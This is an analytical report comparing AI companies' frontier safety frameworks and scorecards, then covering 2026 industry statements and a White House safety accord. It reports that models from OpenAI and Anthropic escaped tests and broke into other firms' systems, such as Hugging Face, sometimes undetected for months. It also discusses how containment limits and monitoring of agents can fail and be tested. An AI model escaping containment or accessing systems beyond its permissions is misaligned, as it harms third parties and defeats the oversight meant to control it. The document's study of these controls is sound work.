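The other comparisons mostly concern the safety frameworks. METR checked the 12 frameworks published by December 2025 for nine elements, such as capability thresholds, protection against theft, and conditions for halting deployment. It quotes the relevant passages and records which companies include each element, but it does not rank the companies.

According to METR's lists, the frameworks from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have all nine elements. Amazon's has eight, because it sets conditions for halting deployment but not for halting development. xAI's has six and Nvidia's has five. Apple has no framework to check.

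This method is good at finding gaps. For instance, only seven of the 12 companies address elicitation, and Nvidia and xAI are among the five that don't. But the method doesn't distinguish vague promises from firm ones. All 12 frameworks address accountability, but that may mean a board that can overturn a decision or little more than an intention to consult outsiders.

### Grading how much each framework specifies

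SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, graded the same 12 companies in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*. It used 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them with safeguards, and governance. A company could score 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% on each criterion. SaferAI gave lower marks for phrases such as "we may consider".

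SaferAI deliberately set a high standard, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing wording on every criterion would score 54%.

The table gives each large company's total and a separate result, calculated from SaferAI's scores and weights, for the five criteria on how a company tests a model's capabilities. These criteria cover elicitation, how often the company tests, how it allows for later improvements to a model, whether outsiders review its methods, and whether outsiders repeat its tests.

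| Company | Total | Capability testing only |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 64% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 36% |
| Meta | 21% | 20% |
| Google | 20% | 24% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 50% |
| Amazon | 18% | 13% |
| xAI | 16% | 2% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 2% |

Amazon and Microsoft have the same total score, but Microsoft's framework is far more specific about testing. Microsoft scored 75% for both elicitation and frequency because it commits to matching attackers' resources and to retesting at least every six months. Amazon scored 25% for elicitation and 0% for frequency.

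SaferAI's score of 0% for Amazon conflicts with METR's finding that Amazon's framework addresses the timing and frequency of tests. Amazon promises to test during training, before deployment and before major updates. SaferAI was looking more narrowly for a schedule for repeating the tests after a set time and after a set increase in the computing power used for training. Amazon has no such schedule. Still, 0% is supposed to mean that a company has not mentioned the subject at all, so 10% might have been more accurate.

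Amazon did best on security, where its 74% for protecting models against theft was the highest of the 12 companies. That score was based on nearly three pages of detail, including named encryption standards. The security criteria contribute about 3.2 of Amazon's 18 points, compared with about 0.6 from the five criteria on capability testing.

### Amazon's 25% for pausing development

One of the 65 criteria asks whether a company has a policy to stop if its safeguards are not good enough. SaferAI's checklist has three parts:

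- a commitment to pause development, deployment or both until the safeguards are sufficient
- a process for pausing development before the risk becomes unacceptable
- a process for withdrawing a model that is already in use

Amazon got 25%, which on SaferAI's scale means that it partly addresses the criterion with limited information. The score seems reasonable because Amazon's promise covers deployment but not development, so it meets at least some of the criterion's first part but little of the second.

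To see how much this score affects the total, the weights have to be multiplied together. The criterion counts for 20% of a subgroup on thresholds and safeguards, the subgroup for 65% of the risk analysis group, and that group for 25% of the total:

0.20 × 0.65 × 0.25 = 0.0325, or 3.25%.

Amazon's 25% score for its policy on pausing adds about 0.8 points to its total (0.25 × 3.25). A perfect score would have added 3.25 points and brought Amazon's total to about 20%. Someone who thinks a testing commitment is worthless unless a bad result can stop the work would consider this far too little weight. SaferAI chose the weights based on its own view of what matters for managing risk, and another group could reasonably choose differently.

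The other companies' scores on this criterion are harder to accept. xAI got 50%, the highest score, for writing that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were material and unjustifiable. SaferAI itself calls this heavily hedged. Google got only 10%. METR, by contrast, lists conditions for halting development at Google but none at xAI. The two groups may have been looking for different things, since shutting down a system could mean withdrawing it from users, which is on SaferAI's checklist but does not halt development. Either way, the difference between 10% and 50% does not measure how likely each company is to stop.

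### How weights and raters affect the ranking

Changing the weights can reverse the order of the large companies. If only safeguards and governance counted, half each, Microsoft would score 26.5%, Amazon 22%, Google 19.5% and Meta 17.5%. If only identifying and analysing risks counted, Meta would score 25%, Google 21.5%, Amazon 13.5% and Microsoft 10%. When all four groups of criteria count equally, the companies are within about four points of one another, largely because each one's strengths offset its weaknesses.

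Small disagreements between raters could also change the companies' ranking. If SaferAI had scored Amazon one step higher on the pausing criterion, at 50%, Amazon's total would have risen by 0.8 points. Amazon is less than three points behind Google, so four increases of that size would put it ahead.

One researcher made the initial assessment of three of the groups, and another assessed governance. Two more then checked the scores for consistency between companies, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained. SaferAI publishes its reasons and supporting quotations for all 780 scores, so readers can challenge any of them, but it does not report how often the raters agreed, as Wang and colleagues do (75.6%). SaferAI also discloses that it helped G42, a company based in the United Arab Emirates, write its framework, which came third with 24%.

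Other scorecards rank the companies differently again. SaferAI notes that its own ranking puts Meta slightly ahead of Google, while AI Lab Watch gives Google 20% and Meta 5%. According to SaferAI, Meta's commitments on modelling risks and monitoring released models are more explicit, but other scorecards also count safety research and model reports, where Google presumably does better.

Fixed criteria can reveal when a company has weakened its wording. When Google revised its framework in September 2025, it removed an example that defined a substantial acceleration of AI research as twice the 2020–2024 rate. It also replaced the names of three internal councils with a reference to an "appropriate governance function". SaferAI lowered the relevant scores. Google may have had good reasons for these changes, and its internal practice may have stayed the same, but outsiders had fewer specifics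 to hold it to.

### Putting thresholds in a common unit

A high score for defining thresholds doesn't mean that the thresholds are low enough, as SaferAI acknowledges. To compare how strict the thresholds are, researchers would have to express them in the same unit. Anterola and colleagues try to do this for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They propose a common minimum threshold for each risk, with a shared way of measuring it. Any company could still choose a stricter one.

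For cyberattacks and biological weapons, their unit is expected harm per year. For each route that an attacker could take, they multiply three quantities:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

They then subtract the harm that would have occurred without AI. Suppose attackers make 10,000 attempts a year by one route, 2% succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $200 million. If a new model increases the attempts to 12,000 and the success rate to 3%, the expected harm is $360 million, so the model adds $160 million.

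When an attack has several stages that must all work, its chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. With four stages and a 50% chance at each, an attack succeeds about 6% of the time. If a model raises the chance at each stage to 60%, the attack succeeds about 13% of the time. A model can therefore double the chance of success without a large improvement at any one stage, and a company that judged each skill separately might miss this.

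The result also depends on how the company releases the model. Anterola and colleagues multiply the added harm by an exposure factor, set at 1 for a model that anyone can use through the developer's online service. The factor is lower for a model restricted to trusted customers and can be higher for one with open weights. If those factors were 0.25 and 2, the $160 million in the example would become $40 million for the restricted version and $320 million for the open one. With a limit of $100 million, the developer could release the model to trusted customers but not to everyone.

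Anterola and colleagues compare the companies' existing cyber thresholds and find that Google's only level and OpenAI's "High" level describe roughly the same harm, so a common minimum looks feasible. But a model could reach OpenAI's level before Google's, because OpenAI's depends on what the model can do and Google's on how much harm would follow. OpenAI's "Critical" level has no equivalent at the other two companies, and Anthropic has no cyber threshold.

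The method's weakness is its inputs. Anterola and colleagues describe their values for attack volumes, success rates and exposure as illustrative. Even their starting point, an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, has a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. A model that increased this harm by 1% would add between $1 billion and $10 billion, so a company with a $5 billion limit could not tell whether to release it. For comparison, losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion.

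For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues conclude that there is too little evidence to support any number. For automated AI research, they abandon expected harm and propose a threshold based on the pace of progress. Evaluators would measure AI progress, establish its normal trend, and check whether a new model breaks that trend. They believe this approach already fits the wording of all three companies.

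Amazon is not one of the three, and its cyber threshold, which concerns help for moderately skilled attackers, would be difficult to convert into dollars. A researcher would have to estimate how many such attackers would try, how often they would succeed and how much damage they would do, and Amazon provides none of those figures. The exercise is still useful because it shows what two companies would have to publish before anyone could tell whose threshold was stricter.

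### Grades from a panel

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index uses expert judgement more openly. Axios reports that seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories for the July 2026 edition. The reviewers relied mainly on company policies, research, press reports and disclosures, so they could consider conduct that neither SaferAI nor Wang and colleagues covered. The institute also sent the companies a survey, which five completed.

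Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Axios gives no grade for Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia or Apple.

The institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and Axios notes that several of the reviewers share its concerns. One of them, Stuart Russell, warned publicly about AI at a United Nations conference the same week. These concerns probably affect which subjects the index includes and how severely the reviewers grade them, though that doesn't make the grades wrong, since people who worry about a risk are often the ones who study it most closely. The weakest category across the industry was "existential safety", which covers plans for controlling AI systems far more capable than today's. A reviewer who thought such systems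 were far off might give that category little weight, which could raise the companies' overall grades.

A letter grade also covers too many subjects to show how well a company tests its models. A company could test them well and still get a C because it had no credible plan for controlling much more capable ones.

Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that publish their models' weights. It told Axios that its customers decide how to adapt and deploy the models and can add the safety controls they need. The objection is partly right, because a reviewer who looks only for the developer's own safeguards will miss the customers'. But it doesn't explain why Mistral has so little to show from before release, when it alone controls a model. According to SaferAI, Mistral had also failed to publish the safety framework it promised in Seoul, which it could have done while still releasing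 its weights.

Mistral, xAI and DeepSeek were also among the four companies that did not answer the survey, along with Alibaba. Their silence may have lowered their grades, or companies with little to report may have been less willing to reply. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was already influencing discussions inside the companies and that taking part "shows that they care". That is a generous interpretation, because answering a questionnaire takes much less effort than changing a release.

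### Why Amazon gets both 67% and 18%

| Comparison | Amazon's result | What the researchers looked at |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 67%; joint fifth of 16 | Amazon's public statements up to the end of 2024 |
| METR | Eight of nine elements | Amazon's framework |
| *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* | 18%; joint sixth of 12 | Amazon's framework |
| Anterola and colleagues | Not compared | Thresholds at three other companies |
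| AI Safety Index, as reported by Axios | No grade reported | Policies, research, press reports and a survey |

Amazon's percentage varies much more than its rank, which is in the upper middle in the first comparison and in the middle in the third. The percentages differ mainly because Wang and colleagues gave a full point for minimal evidence, whereas SaferAI measured companies against the practices of nuclear plants and airlines. A score of 18% is the median in SaferAI's ratings but would be close to the bottom in Wang and colleagues' scoring.

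The scores also cover different subjects. Some of Amazon's 20 points from Wang and colleagues have nothing to do with dangerous capabilities. It got one for offering free AI courses and four for marking AI-generated content, including one it received because its Nova models did not produce audio. None of these would raise its SaferAI score. Amazon can get eight out of nine from METR and 18% from SaferAI because it mentions nearly every subject a framework should cover but is specific about few of them.

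Amazon does worse on testing than its totals suggest. It is joint sixth of 16 for red-teaming in Wang and colleagues' scoring, with only one point out of three, and ninth of 12 on SaferAI's five criteria for capability testing. Microsoft's and Nvidia's scores show how little these two measures have in common. Nvidia scores 67% for red-teaming and Microsoft 33%, but on the criteria for capability testing Nvidia scores 2% and Microsoft 50%. Nvidia had disclosed red-teaming of existing models by 2024, while Microsoft wrote a detailed procedure for testing future ones.

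### Disclosure, wording and conduct

None of these scores directly measures how well a company tests. Wang and colleagues score disclosure, METR and SaferAI score the wording of policies, and Anterola and colleagues analyse what the wording would imply. The AI Safety Index comes closest to measuring conduct, but its reviewers depend largely on what companies and journalists have made public.

Amazon's report on Nova Premier came out in July 2025, after Wang and colleagues had stopped collecting evidence. Had they included it, Amazon would probably have gained two more points, for external red-teaming and for publishing the results of adversarial tests, raising its score to 73%. The report would not have changed Amazon's score from SaferAI, which scores only frameworks. SaferAI made this choice partly because model reports vary so much in detail and because companies that publish more documents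 would otherwise have an advantage. As a result, its score for Amazon leaves out the best public evidence of what the company did.

A company can also keep a good score for the wording of its framework after breaking a promise in it. xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model report. SaferAI mentions this as a limitation of its method, which takes each framework at face value.

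A company can easily raise a score based on wording without doing any more testing. Larkfield, the invented company, could copy the best clause on each of SaferAI's criteria into its own framework and get 54%, well ahead of Anthropic, without testing a single model. It would keep that score even if it then ignored the framework. A company that tested thoroughly but published a two-page policy would score near the bottom. SaferAI responds that a framework is supposed to let outsiders hold a company to account, so one that leaves out the important commitments fails even if the company behaves well. This is a good reason to publish the score, but it doesn't justify reading the score as a safety rating.

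Scoring the companies' conduct would require access that none of these researchers had. At Larkfield, an external auditor could check each promise in the framework against the test logs and report how many the company had kept. An external evaluator could repeat a sample of the tests and compare the results. Both would need Larkfield's cooperation or a law that compelled it. SaferAI found that none of the 12 companies commits to letting outside evaluators write their reports without interference, so a company that admitted evaluators could still try to influence what they published.

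### Which comparison to use

METR's comparison is the quickest way to check whether a company has made a particular promise, because it sets the companies' words side by side. SaferAI's scores on individual criteria are more useful than its totals for judging how firm the promise is, especially when read with the quotations that support them. Both describe the frameworks as they stood in 2025, so neither covers Google's revision of April 2026. The Anthropic policy that SaferAI graded still contained the promise to pause.

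Wang and colleagues are the best source on what companies had told the public about their White House commitments by the end of 2024. A reader interested in testing should use the three red-teaming indicators and ignore the total. Anterola and colleagues can help a reader judge whether two companies' thresholds mean the same thing, but they cover only three companies, and their comparison is least certain for biological weapons. The AI Safety Index is the most recent broad assessment. It is most useful to readers who share the institute's concern with catastrophic risk, or who want to know how experts with that concern see the industry.

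Rankings cannot replace a model's own report, or any statements from external evaluators who had access to the model, as evidence of how well a company tested that model.

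## Amazon's call for "rigorous testing" and the other companies' statements, September to November 2026

Amazon called for "rigorous testing" in reply to a reporter during a public dispute over whether AI companies should slow down. The dispute followed disclosures that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped from tests and broken into other companies' systems, sometimes without anyone noticing for months, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Amazon enters AI safety fray, calls for "rigorous testing," safeguards*. The July attack on Hugging Face, over which California later sued OpenAI, was one of these incidents.

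On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on the industry to slow development. He also wanted AI companies to give outside teams "employee-like access" so that they could "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments", as Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. Within days, the heads of OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft said they favoured a more measured approach, while the heads of Meta and Nvidia distanced themselves from that approach. Amazon said nothing until late on 16 September, when it answered an inquiry from Reuters.

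### Amazon's reply

Amazon's spokesperson wrote, "We don't see it as a choice between progress and safety." The spokesperson said models "should be released when they're ready and safe to use", and that this comes from "rigorous testing and strong safeguards". Amazon added that there were risks "if that doesn't happen collectively", and that it believed the industry, "in partnership with government", would "work through the right protections". It did not call for a slowdown or say whether it would take measures like those its rivals had agreed to.

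Amazon wrote "should" rather than "we will". Its sentence gives an opinion about how companies in general ought to release models, so Amazon would not break a promise by releasing an untested one.

It is also unclear what "that" refers to in "if that doesn't happen collectively". Reuters took it to mean progress in developing AI. But in 凤凰网's *亚马逊：AI模型必须经过严格测试，确认足够安全才能发布* (2026), a Chinese account of the email that Amazon's spokesperson Tom Parnell sent to Bloomberg, the remark comes straight after the sentence about testing and safeguards, so "that" more naturally means releasing models only when they are safe. On this reading, which seems likelier, Amazon would be conceding that careful testing by one company is not enough if others skip theirs. That is an argument for a common standard, although Amazon did not propose one.

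Other outlets made the reply firmer when they retold it. 凤凰网's headline has Amazon saying that models "must" pass strict tests. Asianet Newsable's *AI Security Debate* reported that Amazon wanted companies and regulators to introduce "mandatory protections", but Amazon's quoted phrase was "the right protections", which could be voluntary. The government Amazon hoped to work with did not seem to want mandatory protections. President Trump had called the safety worries a "hoax" and written that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

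Amazon had commercial reasons not to take sides. It invests in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and it rents computing power to the AI industry. According to The Next Web's *Amazon admits its AI models lag behind OpenAI and Anthropic*, Anthropic has pledged to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services over ten years, and an Anthropic-related gain added $16.8 billion to Amazon's earnings in the first quarter of 2026. A slowdown could reduce that income, but it could also give Amazon time to catch up with its own models.

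### What the framework adds to the statement

A spokesperson's reply to a reporter can reasonably omit a list of benchmarks. Amazon also has a policy document, its Frontier Model Safety Framework, and has told the OECD that it uses this framework to define and classify the risks of its Nova models. It is therefore fair to read the reply and the framework together.

| Question | The statement alone | What the framework adds | What remains open |
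|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Which models | "Models", without limits | Frontier models that Amazon develops | What counts as frontier; other developers' models that Amazon sells |
| 2. Which harms | No answer | Three areas of severe risk | Harm from a model that acts against instructions |
| 3. Which tests | "Rigorous testing" | Benchmarks, red-teaming and uplift studies | Which ones, and how many |
| 4. How much elicitation | No answer | "Maximal capability evaluations" | How testers reach the maximum |
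| 5. What is too dangerous | Whatever is not "ready and safe" | A threshold in words for each area | Any score |
| 6. What follows | No release, by implication | No deployment without appropriate safeguards | Whether development and internal use continue |
| 7. Who tests | No answer | Amazon, with outside red-teamers | How much access the outsiders get |
| 8. When | Before release | During training, before deployment and before major updates | Whether any test must come before internal use |
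| 9. What is public | No answer | Information about the evaluation, in connection with the launch | How much, and how soon |
| 10. Who may change it | No answer | Amazon, which revisits the framework at least yearly | Who approves a change, and with how much notice |

With the framework, every question has at least a partial answer. The framework also turns Amazon's opinion into a promise not to deploy its own models beyond a threshold without appropriate safeguards. Most of the September reply's vagueness is excusable in a short answer to a reporter, but Amazon could still have addressed its rivals' measures with a "yes", "no" or "we are considering it".

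Several of the remaining gaps concern the events that started the debate, in which models broke into outside systems during tests. A rule about when to release a model does not cover what the model does before release. More testing could raise the risk of such break-ins, since a realistic test of hacking ability gives a model tools and a target. Amazon commits to developing its models in isolated networks, with firewalls and detailed logs of network traffic. These measures might contain a model that tried to get out, but Amazon presents them as protection against people who want to steal or tamper with its models. It also defines its thresholds by the harm a model could do "if misused", although a model can break out of a test without anyone misusing it.

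Amazon's promise also leaves out models from other developers, which it sells access to through its Bedrock marketplace. If one of those models could guide a novice through making a nerve agent, nothing in the framework would stop Amazon from selling access to it. Because Amazon's own models lag behind the leaders', the models it resells will probably have that capability first.

Amazon Science's *Building trust into AI* lists expert review by third parties among the company's methods for risks such as weapons and cyberattacks, but Amazon named no outside reviewer for cyberattacks in its reports on Nova Premier and Nova 2.0 Lite.

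The framework partly specifies what "collectively" means. Amazon says it will share information about threats and responses to them through bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum. It also commits to working with governments, experts and other companies to keep its thresholds up to date. It doesn't commit to adopting a threshold that others have agreed on, the commitment that would matter most if a competitor released a model with weaker safeguards.

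### Who should do the testing

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, held that each company is responsible for assessing and controlling the risks of its own AI. Huang also rejected stricter state oversight, according to Asianet Newsable. The commentator Zvi writes in *AI #188* that Huang sees safety as an engineering problem and so expects the laboratories to solve it. Zvi adds that Huang becomes a "safety hawk" if they can't, because he is used to chips, which have to be safe and work every time.

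A developer usually knows its model better than anyone else and can act on a problem fastest, which is a reason to let each company control its own risks. But in the Hugging Face case, according to California's complaint, OpenAI learned of the attack from the victim. Hugging Face also had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests. Leaving the judgement to each developer works better if the developer pays for the damage when it is wrong, and in September nobody knew whether a court would make a developer pay.

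In a July essay quoted by Rubio-Licht, before the September dispute, Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, called for a "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous" approach to testing. He went further than Amazon later did by proposing that a US-led standards body, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), do the testing. By mid-September, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before deployment. International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026), which relays a report by The Information, suggests that such a body could let competitors coordinate so that no company had to slow down alone.

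Most American brokerage firms have to belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel them under the oversight of a federal regulator. An AI body modeled on it would have much less power if companies could leave at will, because a company that expected a bad result could do so. Even a weak body could be useful. For example, it could help outsiders compare results by deciding whether testers should measure uplift against a world without AI, as Google does, or against the tools already available, as Amazon does. Much would depend on who wrote the rules, and the three companies named in reports of the talks, all of which have highly capable models, might prefer standards they already meet.

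Elon Musk of xAI suggested that AI companies let rivals test their models before release (Abdullahi, 2026, *Elon Musk’s AI Safety Plan*). xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several Chinese companies would use a shared "test harness", or common set of safety evaluations, with "competitors grading your homework and raising the alarm" if they saw a problem. Rivals have the skill and equipment to test a frontier model, and a strong motive to find its faults.

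They also have a motive to exaggerate those faults, or to go easy on a company that will soon be testing them in return. A shared set of tests gives up much of the benefit of having several testers. Suppose Larkfield, the invented company, has a model with a hidden flaw, and each rival that designs its own tests has a 50% chance of finding it. Four rivals working independently would all miss the flaw only about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). If all four run the same tests, they will mostly miss the same flaws, so the chance that they all miss this one stays close to 50%. Shared tests do make companies' scores comparable, so the best arrangement would probably combine them with tests that each rival designs itself.

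Peer testing would not have settled the dispute over xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 either, because xAI accepted the model's score and contested only whether its limit applied.

OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require leading developers to embed outside evaluators in their work. Zvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI later announced it would admit at least some embedded evaluators itself. Reuters reports only that Microsoft's head joined those who favoured a more measured approach.

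Most of these proposals answer question 7, on who tests, but say little about question 5, on what result is too dangerous. Amodei's comes closest to answering question 5. International Business Times reports that he wants more capable models to meet stricter requirements, including audits and interpretability testing, which examines how a model arrives at its outputs. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She listed several missing tools, including measurement standards, ways to tell relevant outsiders about a failed check, and a duty to fix what the testers find. She pointed to finance and aviation, where outside assessments have repeatedly proved limited. Without a duty to fix problems, a company could release a model even after a rival, a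 standards body or an embedded evaluator had found a danger in it.

### Garman's case for engineered limits

Amazon returned to the subject on 23 November, when Matt Garman, head of its cloud business, Amazon Web Services, published a blog post. Hindustan Times quotes his main claim, that "trust isn't built by making promises about our intentions". He wrote that it comes instead from "engineering systems so that outcomes are controlled regardless of what's running inside them".

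Garman compared calls for a "kill switch" to relying on a car's emergency brake. Drivers depend mainly on the ordinary brakes, the steering and the suspension, and the emergency brake is a last resort. He made several recommendations for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own:

- An agent should have at most the permissions of the person operating it, and often far fewer.
- Developers should stress-test the controls around a model, because the software sometimes behaves unexpectedly.
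- They should monitor it continuously and stop it from acting outside set boundaries.

He also warned that "hype" about safety could distract leaders from this work. *'Get the foundation right'* (Moore, 2026) reports that he urged companies to be bold in deploying AI.

Companies' conduct in 2026 gives some support to Garman's distrust of promises. Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause that it had presented as firm, and OpenAI defended a release by clarifying its framework on the same day. A technical limit is harder to reinterpret than a promise. An agent without permission to move money cannot move it, regardless of what its developer meant by "material uplift".

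Garman gave the best argument for his view a week later, at AWS's annual conference. He said that an agent that goes wrong in 0.1% of its steps has only about a 35% chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error (Mzekandaba, 2026, *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents*). If the errors are independent, the figure is closer to 37% (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). To have a 99% chance of completing all 1,000 steps, the agent could make no more than about one error in 100,000 steps. By the rule of three, a company would need some 300,000 test steps without an error to show such a low rate with 95% confidence. It would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the model, and real use could still differ from the test.

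A limit outside the model avoids much of this difficulty because it works without predicting what the model will do. AWS hopes to go further with automated reasoning, in which software proves that a rule holds in every case that a mathematical description of the system allows. *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI* (All Things Distributed, 2026) says the approach can "formally prove or disprove safety properties" of systems with several agents, such as those handling a customer's bank account. A valid proof covers every transfer, whereas a test of a million transfers could miss the one that goes wrong.

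### Where the argument runs out

A proof covers only the rule as written. Suppose Larkfield proves that its agent can never transfer more than $500 at a time. The agent could still move $49,900 in 100 transfers of $499. Larkfield can add a daily limit, but only if somebody thinks of it, and an agent with broad permissions has many more ways to do harm than anyone will list. Tighter permissions reduce the problem but make the agent less useful.

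Limits on what an agent may do also offer little protection when the information a model provides is itself dangerous. A model can explain how to make a pathogen without permission to move money or open files, because a person would carry out the instructions. Filters can block some of these answers, but they have to classify text by its meaning and will sometimes make mistakes. For weapons, Garman's approach can't replace capability evaluations, because a company still needs to know what its model can do.

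A company also cannot enforce limits on someone else's computer, so Garman's approach gives little protection for open-weight models such as Ergo, which Amazon introduced on the day of his conference speech.

The summer's incidents are a problem for both sides, because models got past the limits that OpenAI and Anthropic had put around their tests. Garman can reply that those limits were badly engineered. But a company that announces a limit is still asking the public to believe that it works, and that claim can be as empty as a promise of rigorous testing. AWS also sells products meant to address the problem. ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026) describes a range of them launched at the conference, including one that gives every agent a verifiable identity. According to Faisal's *AWS re:Invent* (2026), another, Greenlight, keeps agents within rules that the customer sets and the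 agent cannot change, and was still in preview.

### What would show that the limits work

Garman's comparison with cars suggests one kind of evidence. People trust brakes partly because governments set standards for them and can order recalls, and partly because accident records show how often cars fail. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) claims more than a ten-fold reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers, across well over 100 million driverless miles. Waymo produced this figure itself, but the claim includes an outcome, a distance and a comparison, so outsiders can ask how the company arrived at it. The equivalent for agents would be the number of times they exceeded their limits per million actions, compared with the same rate for people with the same permissions.

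Serious failures may be too rare or too well hidden for such records to reveal them early, so a company also has to test its limits on an agent by attacking them. It can easily overstate how many attacks those limits have withstood. Suppose Larkfield runs an agent 1,000 times, the agent tries something forbidden in 40 of the runs, and the limits stop it every time. Only those 40 runs tested the limits, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 7.5% on the failure rate. If Larkfield counted all 1,000 runs, it would wrongly put that bound at 0.3%. A better test would instruct the agent to break out and have a skilled team try to help it.

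Larkfield would also need to show how quickly it notices a failure, since some of the real break-ins went undetected for months. It could stage 200 escapes without warning the staff who monitor its agents, then publish how long each detection took. If the staff caught 190, the detection rate would be 95%, with a confidence interval from about 91% to 97%. An outside evaluator should run at least some of these exercises. METR did something similar when it red-teamed OpenAI's internal monitoring of its agents. In late October, Zvi gave the verdict "More work left to do" in *AI #192*.

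The most demanding part of Garman's claim is that outcomes stay under control "regardless of what's running inside". Amazon is unusually well placed to test this because it sells access to many developers' models. It could put a weak model, one of its own and the strongest model on Bedrock behind identical limits, instruct each to escape, and publish how often each succeeded. If the strongest model escaped more often than the others, how well the limits work would depend on the model, and Amazon would have to repeat the test before putting a more capable model behind them.

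## The White House accord and its first deadlines, September to December 2026

Thirteen days after Amazon called for "rigorous testing", President Trump and executives from six AI companies signed a one-page agreement on how the companies should control their models. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI and Greg Brockman for OpenAI.

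Press reports give the document two titles. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* reports that Trump posted it on his social network as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" and that the agreement is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* joins the two with a colon, and the combined form is probably the full title. "Super intelligence" usually means AI that surpasses people, but on the day of the signing Trump ordered the government to use the phrase for AI in general, so the title does not limit the accord to future systems.

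### Who wrote the accord and who did not sign

Zuckerberg drafted the accord. *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026) relays reports by Semafor and Politico that the idea came from a conversation between Zuckerberg and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, at a state dinner the week before. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Huang and circulated a draft before the executives met Trump for lunch on 29 September. Two of Politico's sources said that Huang and administration officials helped shape the text.

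The accord opens with the position Zuckerberg and Huang had taken earlier in September, that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Amodei, who had called for an industry-wide slowdown, signed it too.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, attended the lunch but did not sign, and it is unclear whether anyone asked them to. Apple did not attend, according to Asianet Newsable's *Mag 7 Voices*. On 3 December, the White House met the signatories again and named the same six companies, with SpaceX in place of xAI, which SpaceX now owns.

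Amazon's absence is awkward because in September it spoke of acting collectively and in partnership with government, and the accord is a fairly undemanding agreement of that kind. Amazon may have had a good reason to stay out. The accord refers to companies "training and deploying frontier models", which could mean companies that do either or only those that do both. On the first reading, Amazon might have had to monitor models it did not build, since it sells access to many other developers' models. On the second, the accord would cover Amazon's own frontier models but not the ones it resells. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that few companies train such models but many more deploy them, and that it remains to be seen whether deployers will adopt the accord.

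### The four layers

The signatories promise four "layers of controls and audits". Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reproduces most of the text.

In the first layer, each company sets up "robust internal controls" to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended during training and deployment. The controls should cover "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats" and ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The last clause responds to the summer's break-ins, which the companies' promises about release did not cover.

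The clause commits a company to having controls meant to prevent its models from breaking into another company's systems, but not to guaranteeing that they never will. If a model escaped again, the company could say that its controls were robust but had failed on this occasion. To assess that claim, the public would need to know what makes controls "robust", which the text does not define.

For the second layer, each company must "empower an internal team" to make sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems. The signatories did not specify whether the team may halt training, block a release or go to the board over a manager's objection. Suppose that Larkfield, the invented company, discovers that the monitoring of a training run was switched off for six hours. Larkfield would satisfy the accord whether its team could only ask the engineers to switch the monitoring back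 on or could also stop the run until it had found out what the model did in those hours.

OpenAI's recent history suggests that a company may not fix a problem just because its staff know about it. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI disregarded staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the attack on Hugging Face. Executives had called for faster testing, which went ahead without appropriate security checks, according to company emails seen by the Times. The same could have happened under the accord if the employees who raised concerns had no authority to delay a test.

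The third layer is an "independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". Even an evaluator would be doing an auditor's job, because they would be assessing the company's controls, and they could finish without asking the model any questions. "As intended" apparently means as the company intended, so a control that does little would pass if the company designed it that way.

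Finally, an independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the teams that run the controls and from the internal and external reviewers, and ensures that the company fixes any problems. This layer could be the most useful of the four because directors can overrule a chief executive who wants to release a model early, and an auditor who reports to them does not depend on the managers whose work is under review. But the committee has no stated power over releases, whereas OpenAI's earlier framework let a board committee delay a release.

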